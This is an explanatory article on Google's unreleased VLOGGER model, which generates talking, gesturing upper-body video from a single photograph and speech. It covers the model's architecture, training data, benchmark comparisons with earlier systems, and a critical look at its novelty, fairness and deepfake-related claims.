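# VLOGGER: Google's unreleased talking-avatar video generator

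## Talking-head video up to March 2024

VLOGGER is an AI model that turns one photograph of a person and a recording of speech into a video of that person talking and gesturing. Enric Corona and five colleagues at Google Research described it in a preprint on 13 March 2024. Corona, Zanfir and Sminchisescu (2025) presented a revised version, *VLOGGER*, at the computer-vision conference CVPR in June 2025. Google has never released the model. Its training videos show speakers from the torso up, so the common description "full-body" in practice means the visible upper body with hands. *Vlogger: Make Your Dream A Vlog* (Zhuang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an unrelated system of the same name from the same winter, which uses a language model as a "director" to turn a written story into a video blog several minutes long.

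VLOGGER grew out of research on talking-head generation, which means making video of a person's head speaking, guided by either audio or another video.

### Diffusion models, body models and deepfakes

A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to remove noise from data. During training, a program takes a real image, mixes in random noise, and scores the network on how well it estimates that noise. The quantity that training drives down, as Tian, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *EMO*, write it for the image generator Stable Diffusion, is

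$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the true noise, $z_t$ is the noisy image at step $t$ (compressed to save computing), $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise, and $c$ is the input that guides the image, such as a caption. To generate a new image, the program starts from pure noise and cleans it step by step. EMO, a portrait-animation system from the Chinese company Alibaba, takes 40 such steps and uses a portrait and a voice recording instead of a caption. Different starting noise gives a different video from the same inputs.

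The process is slow. Tian and colleagues give the computing time for a batch of twelve frames as about 15 seconds in their main text and 18 in their supplement. At 30 frames per second, that is roughly 40 seconds of computing for each second of video.

A 3D body model is a mathematical human figure, usually a mesh of small polygons, whose shape, pose and facial expression depend on a list of numbers. Changing the numbers for the elbow, for example, swings the forearm. A stick figure made of joint positions, or keypoints, is simpler, but Xue, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human Motion Video Generation*, a survey of over 200 papers, that keypoints lose 3D information. A mesh preserves more of it, including how limbs bend and which parts of the body hide others.

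A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. ZDNET's *Google's VLOGGER AI model can generate video avatars from images* says VLOGGER could conceivably lead to "a new frontier in deepfakes". This is plausible because a photograph and a voice clip exist for almost any public figure and for many private people.

### Earlier methods and where each one stops

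Xue and colleagues order audio-driven methods by how much of the person moves, from the lips to the head to the whole body. The research developed in roughly that order.

Lip-sync tools redraw the mouth in an existing video. The best known, Wav2Lip (2020), takes footage of a speaker and a new soundtrack and regenerates the lips to match. During training, a second network scores how well the lips and sound agree. Everything outside the mouth stays as recorded, so the head still nods in time with the old speech. Tian and colleagues asked twenty volunteers to rate videos from 1 to 5. Wav2Lip averaged 3.90 for lip sync, not far below EMO's 4.17, but only 1.66 for vividness, the lowest of five systems. The test was a little unfair to Wav2Lip because every system had to work from a single still image, and redrawing only the mouth leaves the head frozen.

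Face reenactment moves more of the face by transferring a performer's expressions and head movements from a video to the face in another picture. The result can look very good, but somebody has to perform the motion, because a reenactment system can't work from a sound recording alone. Some audio-driven systems have a milder form of this dependence, since they generate lip movements from the sound but take a ready-made sequence of head poses from an existing video.

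Other researchers generated motion directly from audio, without producing realistic video. VOCA, from 2019, takes speech and a 3D template of a head and animates the template. Xue and colleagues estimate that it runs at 60 frames per second on a consumer graphics card. SHOW, from 2023, extends the idea to the face, body and hands, with a separate network for each. Their output is a moving mesh with no skin texture, hair or clothing.

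That is more than a cosmetic fault, because a bare mesh hides details such as the difference between a smirk and a grimace, and people overlook errors in it that they would notice on a face. In *From Audio to Photoreal Embodiment* (2024), Ng, Romero and colleagues at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, generated conversational motion from speech and showed it to online raters, sometimes on a plain mesh and sometimes on a photorealistic avatar. On the mesh, the generated motion compared well with motion recorded from real people. On the avatar, 43% of the raters strongly preferred the real motion. Systems that their makers judged only on meshes therefore probably looked better than they were.

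The closest relatives of VLOGGER are systems that need only one photograph. SadTalker, which first appeared in November 2022, uses the audio to predict expression and head pose coefficients for a 3D face model, which then guide the rendering of the final frames. StyleTalk, from about the same date, adds control over the manner of speaking. Both work on people absent from their training data, a large advance over systems that need footage of each speaker. But both require software to find and crop the face first, and they animate only the cropped area, which excludes the shoulders and hands. This hardly matters for a newsreader in close-up, but it removes much of the performance when a person uses their hands to explain something.

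Tian and colleagues criticize SadTalker and similar systems for a different reason. They argue that a 3D face mesh limits what the video can express, so they dropped the mesh. Corona's team kept a mesh and extended it to the body. VLOGGER predicts from speech how a 3D figure should move, then generates video frames to match that motion.

### One sentence, many gestures

Speech largely determines how the lips move, but it determines much less about the head and very little about the hands. The same speaker can say the same sentence twice and gesture differently each time, and neither version is wrong. Corona, Zanfir and colleagues call this a "one-to-many mapping from speech to video" on the *VLOGGER* project page, and give it as the reason for building both stages of the system as models that sample at random.

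Suppose a speaker accompanies some phrase by raising the left hand half of the time and the right hand the other half. Call the speech $x$ and the recorded motion $y$. A network $f$ trained to minimise the squared error $\mathbb{E}\lVert y - f(x)\rVert^2$ does best by returning the average, $f(x) = \mathbb{E}[y \mid x]$. Here the average is both hands half raised, which the speaker never did. Over many phrases and speakers, averaging reduces the motion to a faint sway. A model that samples avoids this by choosing one fitting gesture and completing it.

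Diffusion models are also trained with a squared error, but their final output is not an average over all possible motions, because the network makes a new estimate at every step from a partly cleaned input. Near the start, the input is almost all noise and the best estimate is close to an average. As the noise comes off, the input begins to lean towards one hand or the other, depending on the random starting noise, and the network then averages only over motions still compatible with that input.

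Talking-head systems used sampling before they used diffusion. Live Speech Portraits, from 2021, predicts a probability distribution over the next head pose and draws from it. Diffusion also does not guarantee lively motion. Ng and colleagues measured how much the body and face move over a sequence, and real recordings scored 2.50. An existing audio-to-motion diffusion model, which they retrained on their own data, scored 1.88, and they describe its output as "dampened". SHOW, which does not use diffusion, scored 0.77. Their own system reached 2.36 by splitting the work between two models. One samples a rough pose for each second of speech, including bold ones such as pointing or clapping, and the other, a diffusion model, fills in the motion between them at 30 frames per second.

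However, gestures can have a realistic amount of movement without matching the speech. Motion clips that Ng and colleagues picked at random from the training data scored 2.49 for movement, almost the same as real recordings, though they had nothing to do with the words. A good system therefore has to sample its motion from gestures that suit the speech. The dampening was also found in a small experiment, with eight hours of conversation from four people. VLOGGER's motion stage is a diffusion model too, but it learned from 2,200 hours of video, and it is hard to say how much of the effect would persist at that scale.

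### Was VLOGGER the first?

In the preprint, Corona's team called VLOGGER "the first approach to generate talking and moving humans given speech inputs". ZDNET repeated the claim, which is false if taken literally.

Ng and colleagues posted their system in January 2024, two months before VLOGGER. It generates a photorealistic face, body and hands from the audio of a conversation, including the still, attentive posture of a person who is listening. The system can only animate people it has been trained on. Each of the four participants gave two hours of conversation inside a dome of cameras, and the researchers trained a separate renderer for each one. They count this as an ethical advantage as well as a limitation, since nobody can use the system to render a person who has not consented. VLOGGER lacks that protection because it needs only a photograph.

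EMO came out on 27 February 2024, two weeks before VLOGGER, and has nearly the opposite limits. It accepts a portrait of anyone, even a painted or animated character, though it was trained only on realistic video. Its training set combined about 250 hours of speech and singing from the internet with two public collections, and included more than 10,000 people. EMO uses no intermediate 3D model and guides motion only with a loose region in which the face may move and an approximate head speed. Tian and colleagues deliberately kept both constraints weak so that the voice would determine the rest of the motion.

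The EMO paper also reports that when the voice is very emotional, the model sometimes generates hands and other body parts that nobody requested, and gets them wrong. Only 3% of its training frames show hands. The paper suggests adding control signals for body parts, which is close to what VLOGGER's 3D body model supplies. This is a fair argument for keeping an explicit body model when hands are shown, though EMO's results suggest that the face alone doesn't need one.

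An older paper counts against the claim more than either of these. *Audio-Driven Co-Speech Gesture Video Generation* (2022) appeared fifteen months before VLOGGER and describes a system, ANGIE, that produces video of a gesturing speaker from a single image and a speech recording. ANGIE splits gestures into common motion patterns and the finer rhythm that goes with the voice. The tests covered four speakers at a low resolution of 256 by 256 pixels. The paper also cites two earlier works that had already produced gesture video, as a finishing step after generating the motion.

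VLOGGER's combination of abilities was new, as far as these comparisons go, although the separate abilities were not. In their abstract, Corona and colleagues wrote that, unlike previous work, their method needs no training for each person, does not depend on detecting and cropping a face, and generates the complete image. None of these three earlier systems had shown all of that together with gesturing hands. Ng and colleagues' system could not add a new person from a photograph, EMO worked on crops around the head, and ANGIE was tested on only four speakers, which is little evidence of how it would handle other people.

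Other researchers saw the same gap. In April 2024, He, Huang and colleagues published another method for turning speech into gesture video, in *Co-Speech Gesture Video Generation via Motion-Decoupled Diffusion Model* (2024). They also described earlier work as mostly producing skeletons without a person's appearance. Xue and colleagues later compiled a table of representative systems, covering work up to August 2024, and listed only one under audio-driven motion of the whole person. They spelled it "Vlogger", but presumably meant Google's model and not the video-blog generator, because the category is for speech-driven systems.

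## How VLOGGER turns a photograph and a voice into video

Suppose someone gives VLOGGER a photograph of a woman at a desk and a ten-second recording of speech. At 24 frames per second, the video needs 240 frames. One neural network turns the recording into 240 sets of numbers that describe how a 3D body model of her build should move while speaking. A renderer draws the moving model, and a second network uses the drawings and the photograph to produce the video. If the user types a script instead of supplying a recording, a text-to-speech program converts it to speech, and the rest of the process is the same.

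### From speech to motion

A sound recording is a list of air-pressure readings. VLOGGER's training data has 16,000 readings per second, so ten seconds of sound contains 160,000. The system first converts this list into a mel-spectrogram, a grid that records how much energy the sound has in each band of pitch at each moment. The bands are spaced roughly the way the human ear separates pitches, so the grid is far smaller than the raw recording but keeps most of what distinguishes one speech sound from another.

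Meanwhile, a fitting program adjusts the 3D body model until it matches the woman in the photograph. This gives her body shape, which stays fixed for the whole video, and her pose in the photograph. Corona and colleagues cite four body models at this point but don't say which one they used. Google's GHUM is the most likely, because three of VLOGGER's six authors also worked on it. *BlazePose GHUM Holistic* (2022) describes GHUM as having separate numbers for body shape, facial expression, body pose and the pose of each hand, which is about what VLOGGER needs.

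The first network is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, with four attention layers that relate the frames of a sequence to one another. For each frame $i$ it produces a facial expression $\theta^e_i$ and a change in body pose $\Delta\theta^b_i$. The pose in that frame is then

$$\theta^b_i = \theta^b_{\text{ref}} + \Delta\theta^b_i$$

where $\theta^b_{\text{ref}}$ is the pose in the photograph. If the woman's elbow is bent at 90 degrees in the photograph and the network's output for frame 40 is a change of 15 degrees, the elbow is at 105 degrees in that frame.

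Predicting the change in pose matters because speech carries almost no information about how a person is sitting or where the camera is. A network that predicted the whole pose would have to infer both, and the woman might jump to a different posture in the first frame. When the network predicts changes instead, an output of zero leaves her as she was in the photograph. Her pose also stays fairly close to the photograph, so the second network can reuse more of what the photograph shows. When Corona's team removed this feature, image quality fell much further than in any other test of the kind. The network predicts her expression directly from the sound, not as a change from the photograph.

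Each frame can draw on earlier frames but not on later ones, a restriction called a causal mask. The team also trained the network on videos of varying length so that it could handle very long recordings. The mask probably makes some gestures harder to predict, because people often begin a gesture slightly before the word it belongs to, and a network that works only from the past has little information about which word is coming.

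### Why the first network predicts motion instead of noise

The motion network is a diffusion model, but it doesn't estimate the noise as Stable Diffusion does. Corona and colleagues got better results by having it estimate the clean motion $x_0$ directly from the noisy motion $x_t$, the step number $t$ and the audio $a$, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x_0 - \epsilon_\phi(x_t, t, a)\rVert^2\right]$$

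(The network keeps the name $\epsilon_\phi$, a leftover from the version that predicts noise.)

The choice affects how large the errors in the motion are. The noisy motion is a weighted sum of clean motion and noise, $x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$, so given $x_t$, an estimate of either part determines the other. But an error of size $\delta$ in the noise becomes an error of $\sigma_t\delta/\alpha_t$ in the motion. Near the start of generation, when $\alpha_t$ might be 0.1 and $\sigma_t$ almost 1, the error in the motion is about ten times the error in the noise.

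Other work on motion supports this. *Taming Diffusion Models for Music-driven Conducting Motion Generation* (2023), a paper on generating an orchestra conductor's movements from music, compared the two targets. The network trained to predict noise did much worse and failed to produce plausible motion over longer sequences. The question isn't fully settled, though. *Back to Basics* (2025) lists noise and clean motion as the two common choices but uses a third target, computed from both.

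There is also a practical reason to predict the motion itself. Tevet, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Human Motion Diffusion Model*, chose it because a program can then check the output for physical faults during training, such as a foot that slides along the floor. VLOGGER has one extra check of this sort, a temporal loss that penalises differences between neighbouring frames:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{temp}} = \lVert \epsilon_\phi(x_t,t,a)_{i+1} - \epsilon_\phi(x_t,t,a)_i \rVert^2$$

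Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}} + \lambda_{\text{temp}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{temp}}$, where the weight $\lambda_{\text{temp}}$ sets how much smoothness counts.

This is a blunter tool than the equivalent in Tevet and colleagues' system. Their velocity loss compares the predicted change between frames with the real change, so a correct fast movement costs nothing. VLOGGER's loss, as written, charges for all movement, including movement that really happened. Suppose the network could otherwise reproduce the real motion perfectly. Minimising the two losses together would then shrink a movement that repeats every $k$ frames to a fraction

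$$\frac{1}{1 + 2\lambda_{\text{temp}}\left(1-\cos(2\pi/k)\right)}$$

of its true size. With an illustrative weight of 1, a slow sway that takes two seconds keeps 98% of its size. A movement that repeats four times a second, about the pace of syllables, keeps only half.

That would badly impair lip movement, so the team used different weights for the face and the body. The head and hands move more smoothly, while facial expressions can change more quickly. This seems a sensible compromise, although it penalizes sharp, emphatic hand movements in training but not quick mouth movements.

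To strengthen the link between sound and motion, the first network also uses classifier-free guidance. In Tevet and colleagues' version of the technique, the network trains without its guiding input 10% of the time, so it learns to generate motion both with and without that input. During generation the program computes both estimates and exaggerates the difference:

$$G_s = G(x_t,t,\varnothing) + s\,\big(G(x_t,t,c) - G(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big)$$

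Here $c$ is the guiding input, which is audio for VLOGGER, and $\varnothing$ means no input. Setting $s$ above 1 makes the motion more specific to the recording but somewhat less varied. Tevet and colleagues used $s = 2.5$ for motion guided by text.

### The control images

The first stage represents the woman in the example as 240 poses of a bare 3D figure. The second network works with images, so a renderer converts each pose into control images, using the camera's field of view, estimated from the photograph.

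One control image is a dense rendering of the body in which each pixel's colour encodes a position on the body's surface. The tip of the left thumb, for example, has the same colour in every frame, so the network can follow it as it moves. Another set of images, the semantic masks, marks each pixel's body region.

Neither of these contains anything about the woman's appearance, so the program colours each point of the 3D body that is visible in the photograph to match its pixel, then renders the body in its new pose. This produces a rough picture of her with her own skin and clothes. It has holes wherever the new pose exposes something the photograph did not show, such as the palm of a hand that was lying face down. The 3D body also lacks hair and loose clothing, so the second network, which also receives the original photograph, has to do more work on those.

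Face-reenactment systems had long used warped images of this kind, but Corona and colleagues argue that diffusion-based systems for animating people had overlooked them. They found that adding the warped photograph made the second network's task easier and helped preserve the person's identity. That seems plausible, because the network now mostly has to repair and complete a picture instead of moving every detail from the photograph to a new place.

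### From control images to video

Google started the second network from a version of Imagen, its text-to-image diffusion model, trained on internal data. Such a model has already learned from a huge number of pictures what faces, hands and fabric look like, but further training on a narrower task can damage that knowledge.

VLOGGER deals with the danger by borrowing from ControlNet, a method that Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023), in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, developed for the image generator Stable Diffusion. They freeze the original model, make a trainable copy of its encoder (the half that analyses the image), and feed the new control input $c$ to the copy. If $\mathcal{F}$ is one block of the network with frozen weights $\Theta$, and $\Theta_c$ are the copy's weights, the combined output is

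$$y_c = \mathcal{F}(x;\Theta) + \mathcal{Z}\big(\mathcal{F}(x + \mathcal{Z}(c;\Theta_{z1});\Theta_c);\Theta_{z2}\big)$$

The two $\mathcal{Z}$ terms are small connecting layers whose weights all start at zero. At the first training step they output zero, so $y_c$ equals the original model's output. The weights can still be trained, because the effect of changing a weight depends on the input it multiplies, and that input isn't zero. Zhang and colleagues found that their model at first produced good images that didn't match the control input, then suddenly began to match it, usually within 10,000 training steps.

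Corona's team fed VLOGGER's control images into the trainable copy. They then added one-dimensional convolutions, layers that mix the values at each position in a frame with those at the same position in neighbouring frames. Without them, the image model would generate every frame separately, and the woman's collar or hair could look slightly different in each one, which viewers would see as flicker.

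Training followed the same order. The control layers first learned from single frames, which can be processed in large batches, and the time layers then learned from short clips. For each example, the program picked a target clip and another frame of the same person as the reference image. It favoured frames further away in time, because a reference that nearly matches the target makes the task too easy for the network to learn much. Unlike the motion network, this one learns to predict the noise, an approach the team took from the version of Imagen it used. The loss has the same form as Stable Diffusion's, with the control images as the guiding input.

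The network produces frames of only 128 by 128 pixels, which another diffusion model enlarges to 256 by 256 or 512 by 512. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) describes the same approach in Imagen, which enlarges pictures from 64 by 64 to 1,024 by 1,024. VLOGGER's larger starting size is useful for people filmed from the torso up. If the woman's face takes up a quarter of the frame's height, it is 32 pixels high before enlargement, and her mouth is perhaps ten pixels wide. At 64 by 64, her mouth would be about five pixels wide, too small to show much of its shape. Even at 128 by 128, the enlarging model has to supply most of the fine detail in her teeth and eyes.

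### Making the video longer

The second network generates a fixed number of frames at a time. To make longer videos, VLOGGER uses temporal outpainting, in which the network starts each new clip with existing frames and continues from them.

Say a clip has 16 frames (an illustrative number) and consecutive clips overlap by 50%. The first pass generates frames 1 to 16. The second takes frames 9 to 16 as given and generates 17 to 24, the third takes 17 to 24 and generates 25 to 32, and so on. After the first pass, every pass adds 8 frames. For a video of $F$ frames, with clips of $N$ frames and $N'$ new frames per pass, the number of passes is

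$$1 + \left\lceil \frac{F - N}{N'} \right\rceil$$

The woman's ten-second video therefore takes $1 + 224/8 = 29$ passes. Without overlap it would take 15, but nothing would make the end of one clip match the start of the next. A 25% overlap would take 20 passes, and a 75% overlap would take 57. Corona and colleagues chose 50% because smaller overlaps gave worse results and larger ones gave no further improvement.

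They report that the method can extend to thousands of frames, or a few minutes at 24 frames per second. Errors could in principle build up, since each clip inherits those of the previous one. Two design features work against this. Every pass receives the control images and the original photograph again, so the woman's face has a fixed reference. The first network has also already planned the motion for the full recording, so a gesture can continue from one clip to the next without a break.

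VentureBeat's *Google researchers unveil VLOGGER* described the published videos as relatively short and noted that the background is static and people do not move around in a 3D space. The control images contain no information about the background, so the system has no instructions for moving it. The training data also contributed to this limitation.

### MENTOR and the "full-body" label

Google built the MENTOR dataset from a large internal collection of videos. Each ten-second clip shows a single speaker from the torso up, mostly facing the camera and mostly speaking English. The team estimated the speakers' movements from the footage instead of recording them with sensors. A program located the joints of the body and hands in each frame, then adjusted a 3D body model until its projection matched those points and moved smoothly between frames. The motion network learned to imitate these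 estimates, including any errors in them.

The team then discarded clips in which:

- the background changed noticeably
- the program detected the face or body only in part, or its estimates jittered
- the hands were completely undetected, for example because the person was handling an object
- the sound was poor

This filtering makes the data cleaner but narrower. VLOGGER learned from people talking in front of a still background with their hands mostly empty. That suits a presenter or customer-service avatar, but the data included few examples of people cooking or playing the guitar while talking.

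The remaining training set had 2,200 hours of video with 800,000 identities, and the test set had 120 hours with about 4,000. That averages just under ten seconds per person in the training set, or one clip, and 108 seconds per person in the test set, or about eleven clips. The training set therefore covers a wide range of faces, but for a typical person the reference image and the target frames came from the same ten seconds, with the same clothes and lighting. The network had little chance to learn how one person's appearance varies from day to day.

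The network trained on people from the torso up, so its training seldom involved generating legs and never covered how a person walks while talking. The "full-body" label still has some basis, because the 3D body model represents a whole person and Corona and colleagues write of "modelling full-body communicating humans". The team's abstract and Corona, Zanfir and Sminchisescu's abstract for the conference paper use the narrower phrase "upper-body gestures". ZDNET wrote of whole torsos and hand movements. *EchoMimicV2* (2024), a paper on a later system of the same type, lists "Vlogger" among the few methods for audio-driven half-body animation.

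### Editing, dubbing and personalization

VLOGGER can also edit an existing video. Suppose the woman wants to remove a blink from a recording of herself. The program keeps her recorded motion but changes the numbers for her eyelids so that her eyes stay open. It then compares the old and new 3D figures and marks the area where they differ, so the user does not have to draw it by hand. The second network regenerates only the marked pixels, which is called inpainting. Corona and colleagues show examples with a closed mouth, closed eyes and eyes that never blink. They report that the method works regardless of the video's length or the person's distance from the camera.

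Dubbing into another language is a larger edit of the same kind. The project page shows VLOGGER taking a video and a new soundtrack, for example in Spanish, and changing the lips and face to match. The translation and the new voice have to come from elsewhere. Since the edit covers only the face, the hands keep the timing of the original speech, much as Wav2Lip leaves head movements timed to the old soundtrack. This could look odd where the translation moves the stressed word to a different part of the sentence. The motion network also learned mostly from English, so languages with other mouth shapes are a harder test than English.

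Personalization addresses a different weakness, which is that a single photograph may not show every detail of a person's appearance. If the woman's eyes are closed in the photograph, VLOGGER has to invent their colour, and the video may look wrong to her friends even if it convinces a stranger. Corona's team showed that fine-tuning the diffusion model on one video of a person, which means training it further on that video alone, gives a closer likeness over a wide range of expressions. In their example, the reference image has closed eyes, and the fine-tuned model renders the open eyes correctly.

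The published example concerns how the person looks, so it doesn't support ZDNET's broader interpretation that VLOGGER can pick up the idiosyncrasies of a person's head movement, such as blinking. If the fine-tuning changes only the network that draws the frames, as the example suggests, the woman in the video would have her own eyes and smile, but her gestures would still come from a model of how 800,000 other people move when they talk.

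## What the tests showed, and where the method stands now

VLOGGER animates the hands and torso, but its main published comparison covers only faces, because the five earlier systems Corona and colleagues compared it with animate only a cropped head. The test videos came from two public collections, HDTF and TalkingHead-1KH. HDTF has only about 300 speakers, filmed from rather similar angles.

### Scores against five earlier systems

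The usual measure of image quality, FID, compares generated frames with real ones as groups. An image-recognition network turns every frame into a list of numbers, and a program computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the real frames ($r$) and the generated frames ($g$):

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

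A score of zero means that the two groups have the same average and the same spread.

Lip sync is measured by LSE-D and mouth error. LSE-D uses a network trained to match voices with mouths, and is the distance between the features it extracts from the sound and from the lips. Mouth error is the distance in millimetres between points on the generated mouth and the same points in the real recording. For identity, the face-recognition network ArcFace measures how far the generated face is from the real one. Jitter measures how abruptly the face's acceleration changes. Lower is better for all five measures. Each cell below gives the HDTF score and then the TalkingHead-1KH score.

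| System | FID | LSE-D | Mouth error (mm) | ArcFace distance | Jitter (mm/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real footage | 0 / 0 | 7.79 / 8.70 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 5.19 / 3.91 |
| VLOGGER | 18.98 / 28.94 | 8.10 / 9.40 | 3.05 / 3.33 | 0.759 / 0.881 | 5.05 / 4.16 |
| SadTalker | 19.44 / 31.45 | 7.73 / 8.17 | 3.01 / 3.10 | 0.874 / 0.961 | 5.51 / 4.26 |
| StyleTalk | 34.16 / 38.98 | 7.87 / 9.46 | 3.79 / 3.44 | 0.692 / 0.663 | 4.34 / 3.19 |
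| Audio2Head | 19.58 / 46.49 | 7.55 / 9.38 | 3.08 / 4.33 | 1.92 / 2.01 | 6.15 / 4.66 |
| MakeItTalk | 22.63 / 34.84 | 8.30 / 10.48 | 3.26 / 3.50 | 0.828 / 0.909 | 6.21 / 4.69 |
| Wang and colleagues' system | 21.23 / 34.52 | 8.04 / 10.18 | 4.48 / 3.49 | 2.52 / 2.93 | 6.46 / 4.70 |

VLOGGER has the best FID on both datasets, by about 2% on HDTF and 8% on TalkingHead-1KH. It also leads on two measures that score images without comparing them to real ones. On one of these, a sharpness measure, it scored 0.621 on HDTF, while the real footage scored 0.562. Generated frames can't be more realistic than real ones, so this measure probably gives high scores to crisp detail whether or not the detail is right.

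VLOGGER is weaker on lip sync. On LSE-D, it came fifth of six on HDTF and third on TalkingHead-1KH, and on mouth error it came second to SadTalker on both. Corona and colleagues call the systems' lip-sync scores comparable. That is fair for HDTF, where the LSE-D scores are close and two systems scored better than the real footage. It is harder to defend for TalkingHead-1KH, where SadTalker scored a better 8.17 against VLOGGER's 9.40.

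The abstract claims that VLOGGER outperforms earlier methods in identity preservation and temporal consistency, but the scores only partly support this. StyleTalk has a lower ArcFace distance and lower jitter than VLOGGER on both datasets. VLOGGER leads on head error, a separate measure of identity, though on HDTF it only narrowly beats SadTalker (0.877 against 0.880).

Corona's team explains StyleTalk's low jitter by saying that it hardly moves the face. A still face would have no jitter, but in the team's own measurements on HDTF, StyleTalk's facial expressions varied more (0.416) than VLOGGER's (0.397) or those in the real footage (0.401). Perhaps StyleTalk keeps the head still but not the expression. A better defence of VLOGGER is that its jitter is the closest to that of real footage on both datasets.

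### The best of three, five or eight

Because VLOGGER samples at random, Corona and colleagues also report its scores for the best of three, five or eight videos per person. On HDTF, LSE-D improves from 8.10 to 7.43, 7.22 and 7.04, and any of the last three scores would put VLOGGER first.

These scores are not comparable with the other systems' single attempts. If the scores of repeated attempts follow a bell curve with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected best (lowest) of $n$ attempts is

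$$m - c_n\sigma, \qquad c_3 \approx 0.85,\quad c_5 \approx 1.16,\quad c_8 \approx 1.42$$

With $\sigma = 0.75$, this formula gives 7.47, 7.23 and 7.03, almost exactly the reported figures, so selection alone could explain the improvement. On TalkingHead-1KH the gains level off sooner, and the best of eight (8.90) is still worse than SadTalker's single attempt.

The exercise shows that VLOGGER's videos differ from one another, which was the team's reason for including it. A user could also benefit from choosing a video by LSE-D, because a program can compute it without the real footage. But choosing the video with the lowest mouth error requires a recording of the person actually saying the words, and someone who had that would have little need for VLOGGER.

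### What each part contributes

Corona's team also ran ablations, tests that remove one part of a system to measure what it contributes. These used MENTOR, so their scores can't be compared with those above.

| Version | FID | Mouth error (mm) | Jitter (mm/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 15.36 | 3.06 | 3.58 |
| Predicts whole poses instead of changes | 52.27 | 4.22 | 6.56 |
| No temporal loss | 16.56 | 3.18 | 4.64 |
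| No classifier-free guidance | 16.54 | 3.32 | 3.49 |
| Control images of the head only | 16.95 | 3.10 | 4.45 |
| No temporal outpainting | 15.88 | 3.25 | 3.70 |
| Outpainting with 25% overlap | 15.90 | 3.23 | 3.61 |

Predicting changes from the photographed pose matters far more than anything else on the list. Without it, FID more than triples.

The temporal loss lowers jitter by almost a quarter, but it could do that by suppressing real motion. Mouth error also fell, so the loss doesn't seem to have harmed lip movement at the weights the team chose. There is no equivalent measurement for the hands.

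Temporal outpainting makes surprisingly little difference to the scores, but they are poorly suited to detecting its effect. A viewer would immediately notice a jump between two clips, but FID doesn't take frame order into account, so it can't detect one. Jitter can, but a jump affects only a few frames per clip and mostly disappears in the average.

A separate test examined the control images. The team animated the first frame of a real video with the motion from the rest of that video, then compared the result with the original pixel by pixel using PSNR. PSNR is defined as $10\log_{10}(\text{MAX}^2/\text{MSE})$, where MAX is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared error. A higher PSNR means a closer match.

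| Version | Face | Body | Hands | Full image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D keypoints | 20.5 | 17.9 | 17.8 | 19.8 |
| Dense rendering of the 3D body | 20.4 | 18.3 | 18.2 | 20.1 |
| With the warped photograph added | 21.6 | 19.3 | 19.1 | 20.7 |
| With training on single frames first, then on video | 22.2 | 20.2 | 20.0 | 21.6 |

The rise from 20.1 to 21.6 corresponds to roughly 30% less squared error. On its own, the dense rendering scores only 0.3 higher than the stick figure and is no better for the face. The 3D body seems to help mostly by making the warped photograph possible, since the program needs a body surface to move the pixels on. The largest single gain for the full image came from the order of training, which is unrelated to 3D. The test used real motion, so it did not measure how well VLOGGER predicts motion from speech.

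### Perceived skin tone, gender and age

The team used the MENTOR test set to compare VLOGGER with its closest competitors by perceived skin tone, gender and age. The earlier systems did clearly worse for some groups than for others, with gaps between light and dark skin, for example, and between young and old faces. VLOGGER's results were much more even. The preprint words this claim more strongly in some places than in others, from "fairly low bias" in the discussion to "little to no bias" in a figure caption and a "fair and unbiased model" in the abstract.

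The evidence best supports the mildest wording of the results. MENTOR's test clips went through the same filtering as VLOGGER's training clips, whereas the other systems learned from different data and could not handle visible torsos, so the comparison favored VLOGGER. The labels record how people look to an observer, which may differ from how they would describe themselves. Similar image quality across groups does not guarantee equally good lip sync or gestures. MENTOR is mostly in English, so the test provides little evidence about speakers of other languages.

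Still, 800,000 identities is a much broader base than earlier systems had, and it is quite believable that this reduced the differences between groups.

### Gestures and the 2025 conference paper

Corona and colleagues assessed the variety of body and hand motion only by looking at the results. For one illustration, they generated 24 videos from the same photograph and speech and mapped how much each pixel's colour varied between them. After one second, the hands and face differed a lot between videos, while the background stayed almost the same. This confirms that VLOGGER makes varied gestures, but random arm movements would also produce such variation. The preprint's main experiments include no study in which people rated the videos. Because the model is unreleased, nobody outside Google can run it to generate videos for such a study.

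The conference paper of June 2025 has the same two-stage design and the same 800,000 identities, according to its abstract. The abstract in the proceedings adds that users can control the video "through text or speech", and repeats the claim that VLOGGER leads on three public benchmarks. The preprint's test sets are HDTF, TalkingHead-1KH and MENTOR, so the third benchmark is presumably MENTOR, which Google made itself. The abstract on the conference website also claims that VLOGGER leads in lip-syncing. That would require new results, since VLOGGER led neither lip-sync measure on either dataset in the preprint's single-attempt scores.

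### An outside comparison

The most informative outside test is in *CyberHost* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which presents a competing system from ByteDance and Zhejiang University. The system generates video of the upper body directly from a photograph and speech, with no separate motion stage. The researchers could not run VLOGGER, so they made their own videos using the photographs and audio from 30 demonstrations on its project page, then compared the two sets. Five professional evaluators also rated the videos from 1 to 5.

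| Measure | VLOGGER | CyberHost |
|---|---|---|
| Rating: lip sync | 2.40 | 4.70 |
| Rating: video quality | 3.26 | 4.52 |
| Rating: natural motion | 3.54 | 4.12 |
| Rating: identity | 4.10 | 4.62 |
| Lip-sync distance (lower is better) | 11.13 | 7.53 |
| Face similarity (higher is better) | 0.470 | 0.522 |
| Confidence of a hand detector (higher is better) | 0.923 | 0.907 |
| Variation in hand position (higher means more movement) | 9.84 | 18.75 |

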